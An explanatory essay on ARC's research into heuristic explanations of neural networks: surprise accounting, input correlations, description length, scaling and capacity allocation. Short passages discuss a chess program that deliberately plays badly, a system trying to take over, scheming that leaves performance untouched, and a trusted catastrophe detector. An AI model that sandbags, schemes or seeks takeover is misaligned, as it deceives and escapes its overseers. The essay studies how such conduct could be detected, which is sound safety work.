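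In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply in a comment. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the chess rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. The researcher now agrees that this was worrying, because someone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact has no clear reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

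ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. Suppose losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. That figure follows from the rules of chess and the two programs, so ARC should be able to derive it more accurately than it could estimate it by playing a set of games. ARC can't excuse a failure to do so by calling the figure an empirical regularity.

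In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how this could reveal a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. The estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the program lose, even though the estimator would never output a statement that the program isn't trying. Similarly, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise when a system starts trying to take over.

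Under the new position, empirical regularities are needed only when data comes from an unknown distribution. The researcher prefers simpler regularities but doesn't draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, a tiny part of a model's weights is enough to represent that "Obama" follows "Barack", while the statement that model M always behaves nicely is about as complicated as M itself.

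The inputs could come from a process that draws them at random and discards any on which M misbehaves, but the researcher argues that no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. ARC instead wants to derive the model's performance from a very large collection of simple facts, which correspond very roughly to a subset of the model's weights.

If the data consist of pairs (x, f(x)) for a randomly chosen function f, no simpler fact explains them, and an explanation can only list the pairs. The researcher expects dangerous models to be different, because misalignment requires internal computation such as planning, memory and inference. The resulting behaviour is a fact about that computation, so there are fewer facts to learn from the data.

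A preference for simplicity also counts against the list of 1,000 photographs, which is much longer than a formula for how the correlation between pixels falls with distance. But it counts against "inputs on which M behaves nicely" only if the description of the data has to make sense without M. The estimator already has M's weights, and if the description can refer to them, it takes only a few words.

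Requiring a description of the data to leave out M is reasonable for text that people wrote before M existed, because M cannot have influenced it. After deployment, M can influence its own inputs. Users may rephrase a request until M answers it, or a company may remove from its test set every prompt that M handles badly. The second case is almost exactly the process that the researcher considers too complicated to take seriously. An accurate description of such data has to mention M.

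For outside tools, the researcher proposes learning facts such as "the calculator gives accurate results" with flexible models like those used elsewhere in machine learning. Training would reward these models for predicting various intermediate quantities. The researcher thinks that learning enough about the environment to predict the network's loss would capture at least everything the network could have learned about the environment. Someone would still have to decide which facts to model, so Matolcsi's worry about where to direct explanatory effort still partly applies.

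Whether an estimator should derive a tool's behaviour or learn it from data depends on what the estimator has access to. If it has the source code of a Python interpreter, it should derive the interpreter's behaviour, but if it has only records of what the interpreter returned, it has to learn the behaviour from them.

None of this has been tested on real data. In the comment, the researcher acknowledges that separating learning about the data from testing the network's machinery still takes real work, and that combining the two kinds of explanation still raises conceptual problems. The researcher feels "pretty good" about finding a solution and believes ARC could test one fairly quickly, but only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC can't do that yet. In the discussion of his post, Christiano says ARC can't fully explain even the simplest networks, and that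 explaining the small AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

The researcher also admits that the new position makes the agenda look much more ambitious, because it moves the difficulty to earlier steps. If ARC can explain every computational fact about a network, Matolcsi's question about brute facts becomes easier to answer, but having to explain every such fact is a much stronger requirement than the one he criticised.

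According to the outside assessment from August 2026, ARC's results on random networks are sound mathematics, but the full agenda is a long shot and ARC has no concrete proposal for estimating rare failures on real inputs. The last criticism is slightly too harsh, since Winer's method of fitting a distribution to examples is such a proposal. However, his only worked case has a single Gaussian input, so there are no correlations to describe.

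## Surprise accounting and the price of naming a correlation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain networks using the simplest sufficient facts about the data, so it needs to measure how much each fact adds to an explanation. Hilton described a method for this, surprise accounting, in ARC's June 2024 post on heuristic explanations. It scores an explanation in bits and adds bits for every coincidence the explanation relies on.

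### Surprise in bits

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin is 1 bit of surprise, ten heads in a row are 10 bits, and a certain event is 0 bits. An explanation's score is

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. The surprise of the explanation is how often it relies on something that happens to be true for no apparent reason. A fact that could as easily have been false adds 1 bit, while anything that follows from what the explanation already contains adds nothing. An explanation is better when the sum of the two surprises is lower.

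ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Proof length and tightness have no common unit, but surprise accounting measures both of its terms in bits, so they can be added and any two explanations can be compared.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight input bits. Seven AND and OR gates, arranged in a tree, combine these bits into one. A second tree of the same shape takes the same eight bits, and a final gate combines the two trees' outputs. Some wires have NOT gates, which flip a bit. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

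Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip that came up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. If its two inputs are independent and each is TRUE half the time, the gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is then 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

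The NOT gates also follow a pattern across corresponding wires in the two trees. In each of the eight pairs of wires that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, both wires have one or neither does. The trees therefore start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. If two corresponding gates are an AND and an OR, their outputs are again exact opposites. If they are the same type, the correlation averages out to zero. As long as the explanation treats the gate types as random, each layer of gates halves the correlation, to −0.5, then −0.25, and finally −0.125 at the last OR gate.

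Both inputs to that gate are then FALSE with probability 1/4 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. The explanation now takes 16 bits, 15 for the pairs of wires and 1 for the OR gate, which brings the total to 107.17 bits.

Finally, wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means one tree computes the negation of the other. The OR of a value and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

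| What the explanation contains | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The OR gate, the NOT gates and the AND/OR pairs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

How much a named correlation lowers the total depends on what else the explanation names. Naming the partial correlations takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so on its own it barely helps. But once they are named, describing the AND/OR pattern takes 7 more bits and removes the remaining 91. If we instead treat the NOT gates as random, the two trees are as likely to agree as to disagree, so those 7 bits save nothing and the total rises to 114.25.

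This makes good explanations harder to find. Suppose somebody has tested only 200 of the 256 inputs. The total is then 84.0 bits with the OR gate alone, 87.2 with the NOT gates added, and 23 with the full explanation. A search that adds one pattern at a time and keeps only improvements would stop at 84.0. In 2024, ARC planned to start from a generic explanation with many adjustable settings, such as whether two wires match, and to tune them all by gradient descent while the network trains. This avoids adding patterns one at a time, but gradient descent also works by small improvements and could get stuck in the same place.

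If the search succeeds, the explanation applies beyond the tested inputs. The 23-bit explanation found from 200 inputs also proves that the other 56 give TRUE. Hilton suggests doing the same with real networks, by finding the best explanation for their behavior on samples and then checking what it implies about cases too rare to sample.

A better explanation is also unlikely in this example. The circuit's designer chose one tree at random, built the other as its negation and joined them with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would have that form with probability 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million, so the design reflects 23 bits of deliberate selection. When the total surprise equals the amount of selection, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

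### A trained network with ten weights

ARC uses the same comparison to define "full understanding" of a trained network. The total surprise must be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

The simplest case it describes is an AlgZoo network with ten weights, which reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into regions and computes a different weighted difference of the two numbers in each. ARC's explanation checks the following facts:

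- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- Which of the two numbers has the larger coefficient in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- In two other regions, the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which costs about 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC considers it plausible that training had to do about this much selection, since an accurate network probably needs those nearly equal coefficients.

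Checking every region would not work for much deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon take more bits than the weights, whose size is an upper limit on how much optimisation they can contain. ARC has more or less explained a 32-weight network but not one with 432 weights. The inputs to these networks are independent Gaussian numbers, so none of the explanations had to include a correlation in the data.

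### When an input correlation is worth naming

A similar calculation gives a rule for input correlations. Take two Gaussian variables X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and call their correlation ρ. Someone who presumes independence gives Y a standard deviation of 1 even after seeing X. In fact, once X is known, Y has mean ρX and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Recording Y to a fixed precision takes fewer bits when its spread is smaller, and the average saving per example is

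log₂(1/√(1 − ρ²)) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Against this we have to set the cost of stating ρ. N examples determine a weak correlation only to within about 1/√N, so it would be wasteful to state it more precisely. That leaves roughly √N distinguishable values, and choosing one of them costs log₂√N = ½ log₂N bits. Naming the correlation reduces the total surprise if

−(N/2) × log₂(1 − ρ²) > ½ log₂N

For weak correlations, this is approximately ρ² > ln N / N.

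| Correlation | Bits saved per example | Examples needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | The first few |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0073 | 640 |
| 0.01 | 0.000072 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000072 | 17 million |

With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, a correlation must exceed about 0.015 to be worth naming. This threshold is too low for a search over many pairs. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has 523,776 pixel pairs. Even if all the pixels were independent, about 500 pairs would have correlations above the threshold by chance in 50,000 images.

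An explanation that picks out particular pairs should therefore also count the bits needed to identify them, which is log₂(523,776), or about 19, per pair. This raises the threshold to about 0.027, a correlation that would almost never arise by chance. A correlation of 0.01 then needs about 390,000 examples instead of 117,000.

The length of an explanation also depends on how it describes the correlations. Suppose every pair among 100 pixels has a correlation of 0.01. With 50,000 images, stating the correlation of any single pair takes more bits than it saves. But if the explanation leaves out all the correlations, the estimated chance that a unit adding up the pixels exceeds 30 is about 12 times too low. The single statement that every pair has a correlation of 0.01 saves 0.22 bits per image, so within a few dozen images it saves as many bits as it takes to state. Correcting the presumption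 of independence therefore takes far fewer bits when one hidden cause accounts for many weak correlations than when each has its own cause.

### Are the inputs part of what is being explained?

The break-even rule counts the bits a correlation saves in describing the inputs, but ARC usually wants to explain a property of the network, such as its low loss. A correlation can matter greatly for one of these purposes and not at all for the other.

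Suppose we want to explain how often a unit's weighted sum of the earlier 100 pixels, which have pairwise correlations of 0.5, exceeds 30. Stating the correlation saves 46.7 bits per image in describing the pixels, whatever the unit does, but how much it saves in predicting the unit's behaviour depends on the unit's weights.

| What the unit does | Bits saved per image in describing the pixels | Bits saved per image in predicting whether the sum exceeds 30 |
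|---|---|---|
| Adds all 100 | 46.7 | 2.3 |
| Adds 55, subtracts 45 | 46.7 | 0 |
| Adds 50, subtracts 50 | 46.7 | 0.002 |

The naive estimate was already right for the unit that adds 55 pixels and subtracts 45, so naming the correlation would only increase the total surprise. For the unit that adds 50 and subtracts 50, naming it would start to reduce the total after about 3,100 images.

Surprise accounting also requires a choice about whether to count the input statistics. One convention takes them as given and counts only facts about the network toward an explanation's total surprise. Including pixel correlations then adds nothing to the total, so an explanation should include every one that improves its estimate. This is reasonable when a formula specifies the inputs, as in AlgZoo. With real data, the convention gives no reason to prefer one shared cause to a list of 4,950 separate correlations.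 It also needs a separate rule against taking the network's good behaviour as given.

The other convention counts each input statistic toward the explanation's surprise. This rewards short descriptions and leaves out correlations that add more surprise than they remove. If the reduction in surprise is measured on the inputs, the best explanation is a good model of the data, including details that the network ignores. If it is measured on the loss, the explanation includes only what affects the loss, so it may omit a correlation that matters only in a rare failure. Hilton acknowledged in 2024 that ARC was considering other objectives for events too rare to sample.

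The circuit example doesn't settle the matter, because it covers all 256 inputs and involves no input distribution. ARC currently combines the two conventions by preferring simple facts about the data and then taking them as given. In *Returning to ARC*, separating these facts from facts about the network is a goal that doesn't yet have a working method.

Under either convention, a lookup table can count as an explanation. A table of the circuit's 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so its total is the same as with no explanation. Running the circuit on every input also totals 256 bits, since each result is as surprising as a coin flip. The 23-bit explanation is far better than the table. But if the outputs had no pattern, no explanation would do better than the table, and the Alignment Research Center would accept it as good enough.

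The same applies to a network that has memorised its training data. Suppose it has learned random labels, each one of ten classes, for 50,000 photographs. Each label carries log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a table of them takes about 166,000 bits, and no explanation can be much shorter. If the labels were correct, an account of how the network recognises objects might need far fewer bits. If we took the labels as given, the table would add no bits, but it would still be surprising that the network reproduces them.

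### Minimum description length and the Bayesian information criterion

Statisticians have long used similar sums to choose between models. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model. This total is larger than necessary when the model has too few parameters to describe the data well, or so many that the model itself takes too long to describe.

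The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a simple formula for the same trade-off. For a model with k parameters fitted to N examples, it is k ln N − 2 ln L, where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower values are better. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts it to bits:

(k/2) × log₂N + log₂(1/L)

Each parameter therefore takes ½ log₂N bits, the same as a correlation in the break-even rule. The formula is an approximation for cases with many more examples than parameters. A full list of correlations for 32 × 32 images has about ten times as many parameters as CIFAR-10 has training images, so the formula is unreliable for such a list.

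ARC describes its total as very similar to the BIC, but surprise accounting and minimum description length answer different questions. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and scores explanations of its behaviour, as Hilton explained when a reader raised the comparison, while minimum description length looks for the best model of a dataset. If the dataset is the circuit's 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, the best model is a trivial circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. That model describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its two trees of gates, always outputs TRUE.

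Under minimum description length, "this model always behaves well" could therefore count as a summary of test results, while surprise accounting would require an explanation based on the network's internals.

By this standard, the break-even rule for input correlations is ordinary minimum description length, because it selects a model of the inputs. The rule is part of an explanation of the network only when someone uses those correlations to calculate what the network does.

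### The reference class

Noticing the final OR gate added 1 bit of surprise because the calculation treated AND and OR as equally likely, just as it treated a wire as equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. These assumptions define a reference class, the collection of circuits from which the actual one is treated as a random draw. When a reader asked why the OR gate adds only 1 bit, Hilton conceded that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and that this was an obstacle to formalising the method.

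Other ways of counting bits are easy to defend. The reader argued that an explanation's total should also include the bits needed to specify which gate it means, which would add 3.9 bits for a circuit with 15 AND and OR gates. There are also 16 possible gates with two inputs, not just AND and OR, and specifying one of 16 takes 4 bits. The 23-bit explanation would still come out ahead under these choices, because it beats its nearest rival by 84 bits. But accounting for the NOT gates reduced the total by only 0.08 bits. If the reference class had NOT gates on 35% of wires instead of half, describing their pattern would take 15.2 bits and would no longer be worthwhile on its own.

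ARC's figure of 40 bits for the ten-weight network also depends on such choices. For example, specifying a weight's sign takes 1 bit only if positive and negative weights are equally likely.

The choice of reference class can determine whether naming a correlation in data is ever worthwhile. Naming a correlation ρ takes ½ log₂N bits if all values between −1 and 1 are about equally likely. If 999 pairs in 1,000 have no correlation at all, naming one in a particular pair takes about 10 more bits, and a correlation of 0.01 needs about 260,000 examples, instead of 117,000, before naming it saves as many bits as it uses. If the reference class contains only independent pixels, a measured correlation is a coincidence, and naming it uses as many bits as it saves, so no correlation is worth naming, however strong.

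An extra 10 bits hardly matters for a correlation of 0.9, which saves about 60,000 bits over 50,000 examples, but it matters a lot for a weak correlation that takes about as many bits to specify as it saves.

Minimum description length has a similar difficulty, because the length of a description depends on the language. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, whatever is being described. But that constant could easily be larger than the 23 bits at stake in the circuit.

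Later work has not solved the problem. In 2024 Hilton said that ARC was preparing a paper on these questions but had not resolved the core issue. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which appeared that October, ran into a closely related difficulty when it considered requiring an estimator's errors to average zero over a distribution of problems. It said that perhaps the greatest drawback was that the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary. The paper aims for an approach that needs no such distribution, but it found no formal property that it considered satisfactory.

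Some quantities have an obvious reference class. One of the paper's examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Treating each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 gives an estimate of 20 × 4.5 = 90, and the true sum is 78. The weights of a trained network and the pixels of a photograph have no equally obvious reference class.

ARC has since put more effort into matching the efficiency of sampling. This goal is easier to work with and more relevant to predicting rare failures. It also avoids having to assign an amount of surprise to each fact. But a single estimate can be accurate by luck, so the comparison has to average over many networks, and someone still has to decide which ones. For the AlgZoo models, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights or, with more compute, retraining from different random starting points.

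Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more direct approach, which borrows the idea of sophistication from the theory of computation. Roughly, the sophistication of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks like a typical member. For the circuit, the program might specify the set of all circuits in which one tree negates the other. The reference class then becomes part of the explanation, so the length of its description counts toward the length of the explanation.

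A program's running time matters as well as its length. AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set, can be reproduced from a very short description consisting of the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but doing so means repeating all of the training. Winer therefore suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls many of his thoughts on this part of the agenda "half-baked", because ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

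## Whether the price stays affordable as models and data grow

In surprise accounting, each correlation an explanation has to name adds to its length. A complete list of correlations is manageable for small images, but for larger inputs it soon becomes longer than the network. How much an explanation can shorten the list depends on what the correlations have in common and which of them affect the network.

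### The length of a complete list

An input with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and about n³/6 groups of three. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 values. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for image networks, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Order matters in text, because "snow fell" and "fell snow" have different frequencies. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore has 50,000² ordered pairs.

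| Input | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale image | 307,000 | 80 million |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Adjacent tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |

ResNet18, the image network in the experiments of Refinetti and colleagues, has about 11 million weights in its standard form. The list of pairs for the colour image has a thousand times as many entries. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 70 times the number of adjacent token pairs. But GPT-3 processes up to 2,048 tokens at once, and a separate table of pairs for every distance would contain 5 trillion numbers, about 30 times the number of weights.

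A larger network can have more weights than an image has pairs, but still far fewer than it has bigger groups. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes of models with trillions of parameters. A network with one trillion has about 90 times as many weights as the colour image has pairs, but the image has almost 600 groups of three for every weight. Doubling an image's width and height also multiplies the number of pairs by 16 and the number of groups of three by 64.

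### Shorter descriptions

Nobody has to list the pairs one by one if a rule covers many of them.

| How to describe the pairs in a 224 × 224 colour image | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 11 billion |
| 100 shared patterns | 15 million |
| One covariance for each separation | 900,000 |
| Only neighbouring pixels | 450,000 |
| A power law | A handful |

The third row uses translation symmetry. The correlation between two pixels in a photograph depends mostly on the distance and direction between them, so one number can cover every pair with the same distance, direction and two colours. The symmetry leaves out anything that depends on position, such as the sky at the top of a landscape. It fits MNIST poorly, because the digits sit in the middle and the corners are almost always blank. It also helps less with larger groups, since about 10¹¹ groups of three remain.

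A power-law spectrum replaces the 900,000 numbers with an overall strength and an exponent, or a few of each for colour images. It leaves out differences between directions, such as the greater number of horizontal and vertical lines in pictures of buildings. Like any description that uses only pairwise statistics, it also leaves out the phases of the waves, and therefore the edges.

A covariance matrix has low rank, or nearly so, if a few shared patterns account for most of it, as in factor analysis. This is only loosely true of photographs. If 224 × 224 greyscale images have the spectrum that Ruderman and Bialek measured, and overall brightness is removed, the 100 strongest patterns contain about 30% of the variance and the 1,000 strongest about half. Reaching 90% takes about 25,000 patterns, half of the total. For text, keeping only the strongest patterns tends to lose information about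 rare words. Suppose a first name and a surname always occur together, but only once in a million words. Their covariance is about one in a million, so a low-rank approximation will probably drop it, even though each name predicts the other perfectly.

Sparsity means that most entries are close to zero and can be left out. A text of 100 million tokens contains at most 100 million different adjacent pairs, 4% of the possible ones. But each entry on a sparse list needs an address, which takes about 31 bits for a pair of tokens. A sparse list also omits weak correlations that matter together. For example, ignoring correlations of 0.01 among 100 pixels made a naive estimate 12 times too low. For images, an explanation can include only the correlations between neighbours, with the rest inferred by maximum entropy, but this makes long-range correlations too weak.

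Learned representations can also describe relationships among more than two variables. A trained encoder turns pixels or words into features, and the explanation describes how those features depend on one another. The explanation omits whatever the encoder discards. The encoder's weights also count as part of the description, so an encoder with 100 million weights, which is much larger than the table of 900,000 numbers, is useful only if it captures something the table does not.

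### How the list grows with the data

With more data, weaker correlations become worth naming. Rank the correlations by usefulness, and suppose the kth saves A × k^(−a) bits per example and costs c bits to state. Over N examples it saves N × A × k^(−a) bits, which exceeds c as long as k is less than

K = (NA/c)^(1/a)

So about K correlations are worth naming. If A = 1, c = 20 and a = 2, then K is √2,500 = 50 with 50,000 examples and 500 with 5 million. A hundredfold increase in data therefore makes the list ten times longer.

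Naming the 50 correlations takes 1,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per example, while naming the 500 takes 10,000 bits, or only 0.002 per example. The unnamed correlations would together have saved about A × K^(1−a)/(a − 1) bits per example, which also falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

The result depends heavily on a, which measures how quickly usefulness declines down the ranking.

| a | Growth of the list when the data grow a hundredfold |
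|---|---|
| 3 | 5 times |
| 2 | 10 times |
| 1.4 | 27 times |
| 1.1 | 66 times |
| 1 | 100 times |

If a is 1 or less, the list grows at least as fast as the data until it includes every correlation, and the work per example never falls before then.

The derivation simplifies by treating c as fixed, although c grows with N because it includes the ½ log₂N bits needed to state a correlation precisely enough, plus the bits for its address. For the pixel pairs of a 32 × 32 image, c rises from about 27 bits to 30 as N goes from 50,000 to 5 million, so the list becomes 9.4 times as long instead of 10. More seriously, the derivation assumes that each correlation saves the same number of bits whichever others the explanation includes, which was false for the logic circuit with two trees of gates.

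### Scaling laws and epiplexity

Scaling laws give some evidence about a. These are formulas for how a network's loss, its average surprise per token, falls as the network and its training data grow. A common form is

L = E + (M₀/M)^α + (D₀/D)^β

where M is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The last term is the loss due to limited data, which corresponds to the correlations not yet worth naming. In the derivation that loss falls as N^(−(a−1)/a), so β = (a − 1)/a and the list grows as D^(1−β). The widely used Chinchilla fit for language models has β = 0.285. This gives a = 1.4, and a hundredfold increase in text makes the list 27 times longer.

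Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reach the same exponent by a different method. They ask how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset. They use minimum description length to choose one program from all those that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit. The length of that program is the dataset's epiplexity. The expected length of the data when encoded with that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity, because no fast program can find a pattern in it, even though a short program produced it.

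Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Writing down every weight would greatly overstate how much a network has learned, so they encode the training process instead. Their simpler estimate adds up the difference between the loss at each training step and the final loss. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls almost at once. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" and counts only the information that the student could not already predict. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well.

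They applied the rigorous method to web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks of up to 160 million weights. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. Strong correlations can therefore have short descriptions. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in much the same way everywhere, and most of the remaining information is the exact brightness of each pixel, which is unpredictable.

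For larger datasets, they combined the simpler estimate with published scaling laws. If compute is unlimited, the epiplexity of D tokens is

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

For a trillion tokens of text, this comes to about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 0.09 bits per token, compared with about 2.7 bits per token that remain unpredictable. For a hundred trillion tokens, the total is 27 times as large, but the amount per token falls to 0.024 bits.

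The matching exponents support the claim that useful structure grows more slowly than the data, at least over the range where the scaling law holds. They don't independently confirm the derivation, because both calculations start from the same power law for the loss. They also don't show that language models learn only correlations between pairs.

The list of useful facts also has to stay short relative to the network. For a fixed amount of compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts the lowest loss when the number of weights grows as D^(β/α), where D is the amount of text and α = 0.339. A hundredfold increase in text then goes with 48 times as many weights, so a list that grows 27-fold becomes shorter relative to the network. If a company adds data but keeps the network the same size, the list eventually becomes too long for the network to learn in full.

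The evidence is less consistent for images, where the fitted values of β are 0.57 for 8 × 8 images, 0.82 for 16 × 16 and 0.40 for 32 × 32. A hundredfold increase in data could therefore make the list 2 to 16 times as long.

### Why the network's size might be enough

The main reason to expect a manageable explanation is that the network had to store the same regularities that the explanation must describe. If the network predicts "Obama" after "Barack", something in its weights represents that link, so an explanation about as large as the weights should have room for it too.

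ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* applies this idea to GPT-3. It suggests that an explanation of a behaviour, such as the correlation between "happy" and "smile" in the model's output, might need at most 175 billion parameters. Nobody could read such an explanation, but a computer might find it while training the network. If training consisted of trying random networks, searching through explanations of the same size would take no longer. If training improved the network by small random changes, the same would be true only if each change to the network required an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thinks the argument plausibly extends to gradient descent, which is harder to analyse.

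The same post gives a counterexample to the idea that explanations are always smaller than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of a particular correlation between cells may involve a pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern affects the statistics only if it often arises by chance while the game runs, so a search that examines as many random cells as the game simulates should find it. ARC can therefore still claim that finding the explanation takes about as much computation as running the game, but not that the explanation is always shorter than the rules.

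In *Competing with sampling*, ARC gives another reason: an object with much more independent structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence". A counting argument makes this plausible. There are 2ⁿ possible networks with n bits of weights. If a random network has a set of unrelated surprising properties with probability 2^(−m), the expected number of networks with all of them is 2^(n−m). When m is 100 more than n, this is 2^(−100), so almost certainly no such network exists.

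These arguments concern structure in the weights, but an estimate also depends on input structure that the network never learned. Correlations between pixels affect the variance of units even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about photographs. The number of regularities a network has learned therefore doesn't limit the number of input correlations that affect the estimate.

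The network's size limits how many covariances an explanation needs to include. Suppose the first layer has 1,000 units and takes the 150,528 values of the colour image as input, which gives it 151 million weights. Pixel covariances can affect later layers only through the variances and covariances of the 1,000 weighted sums, and there are only 500,500 of these, far fewer than the weights. The sums have 167 million third-order cumulants, slightly more than the number of weights, and 42 billion fourth-order cumulants. An explanation as large as the network can therefore include every variance and covariance of these sums, but it has to select among the higher-order cumulants.

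### Capacity allocation

Another of Matolcsi's objections, which he calls the problem of capacity allocation, concerns what the explanation should include. In the plan he describes, the search for an explanation gets a compute budget, ideally a small percentage of the compute used to train the network. The search builds the explanation piece by piece, using a loss function to select which pieces are worth the effort. If the loss function rewards the wrong things, the budget may run out before the search reaches anything relevant to deception.

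Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and it uses both facts but has learned no theory that connects them. By most measures, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. A search that rewards the better explanation could use its compute to rederive Newton's theory, which the network never used. Such discoveries could take arbitrarily more compute than training did.

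Restricting the search to facts about the network's own thinking wouldn't solve this, even if someone could separate them from facts about the world. Matolcsi expects the network's psychology to contain countless puzzles that the network can't explain either. He worries that the natural remedy, explaining only what the network itself understands, treats the network too much like a person. He thinks the question of what a network understands makes no sense for a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

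ARC also considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search. The detector would be a weaker but trusted AI system, given a long time to judge whether each action of the stronger system was catastrophic. The search would look for an explanation of why the detector rarely raises an alarm, working backwards from its verdicts to the relevant parts of the stronger system. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for tracing the verdicts back.

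A commenter was more optimistic because training already solves a similar problem. A network can't memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on for every object, yet gradient descent somehow determines which facts the network stores and which it derives from something more general. Optimising explanations with a suitable loss function might divide facts in the same way. Matolcsi replied that such a loss function could still miss scheming that doesn't affect performance.

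In 2026 the researcher who had returned to ARC gave a different answer. ARC now wants one explanation of roughly the network's size that helps with typical questions about the network, rather than an explanation chosen to suit a particular question. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. The estimator's compute is also adjustable, so the explanation can leave out unimportant details with no structure, and the estimator handles them by computing for longer. The researcher thinks this removes the need for capacity allocation when explaining the network's computation.

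The problem remains for facts about the data. ARC proposes choosing them by whether they help predict the network's loss. In Matolcsi's example, if the network treats the apples and the Moon as unrelated, stating both facts predicts its loss about as well as a theory of gravity would, so there is little reason to search for the theory. But ARC's preference for simple facts favors the theory, since one law could replace many separate observations.

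This criterion is better at including facts than at leaving them out, so it may capture much more than the network has learned. For example, the loss of a network that predicts tide tables badly depends on the real tides. A good model of tides could therefore help predict that loss, even though the network contains no such model.

Whether a fact meets the criterion also depends on the amount of data. Suppose a fact takes 30 bits to describe and changes the loss by one bit on one input in a billion. Including it saves 1,000 bits over a trillion inputs, easily enough to justify the description, but only 10 bits over ten billion inputs, which is too few. More data therefore adds rarer facts to the list, but never a fact that has no effect on the loss. If such a fact matters to a rare failure, we would have to find it in the explanation of the network's own computation.

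### Length, search and use

An explanation has a length, and finding it and using it both take computation. The matching sampling principle limits all three, but they can grow at very different rates, and reducing one often increases another.

Epiplexity is an example of how a short description can take a lot of computation to use. The 9 × 10¹⁰ bits for a trillion tokens are about a twelfth of the storage needed for 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. But those bits describe a training run, and decoding them means repeating the run. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes three times as many operations per token as running the network, so repeating a run on a trillion tokens would take as much computation as running the finished network on three trillion. That is far too much for an estimator that has to compete with a modest number of samples.

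More computation can also shorten an explanation. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells after 64 steps of a simple rule. With limited compute, the best networks predicted the final row directly. Their descriptions grew longer as compute increased, probably because they were learning more of the moving patterns that the rule produces and how these collide. With enough compute, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the description suddenly became much shorter, probably because these networks were simply applying the rule. Finzi and colleagues think that natural data could also have much simpler descriptions, such as the basic laws of physics, but that no computer we could build would be able to use them. Any explanation of photographs or text that we can use will therefore be much longer than the shortest one that exists.

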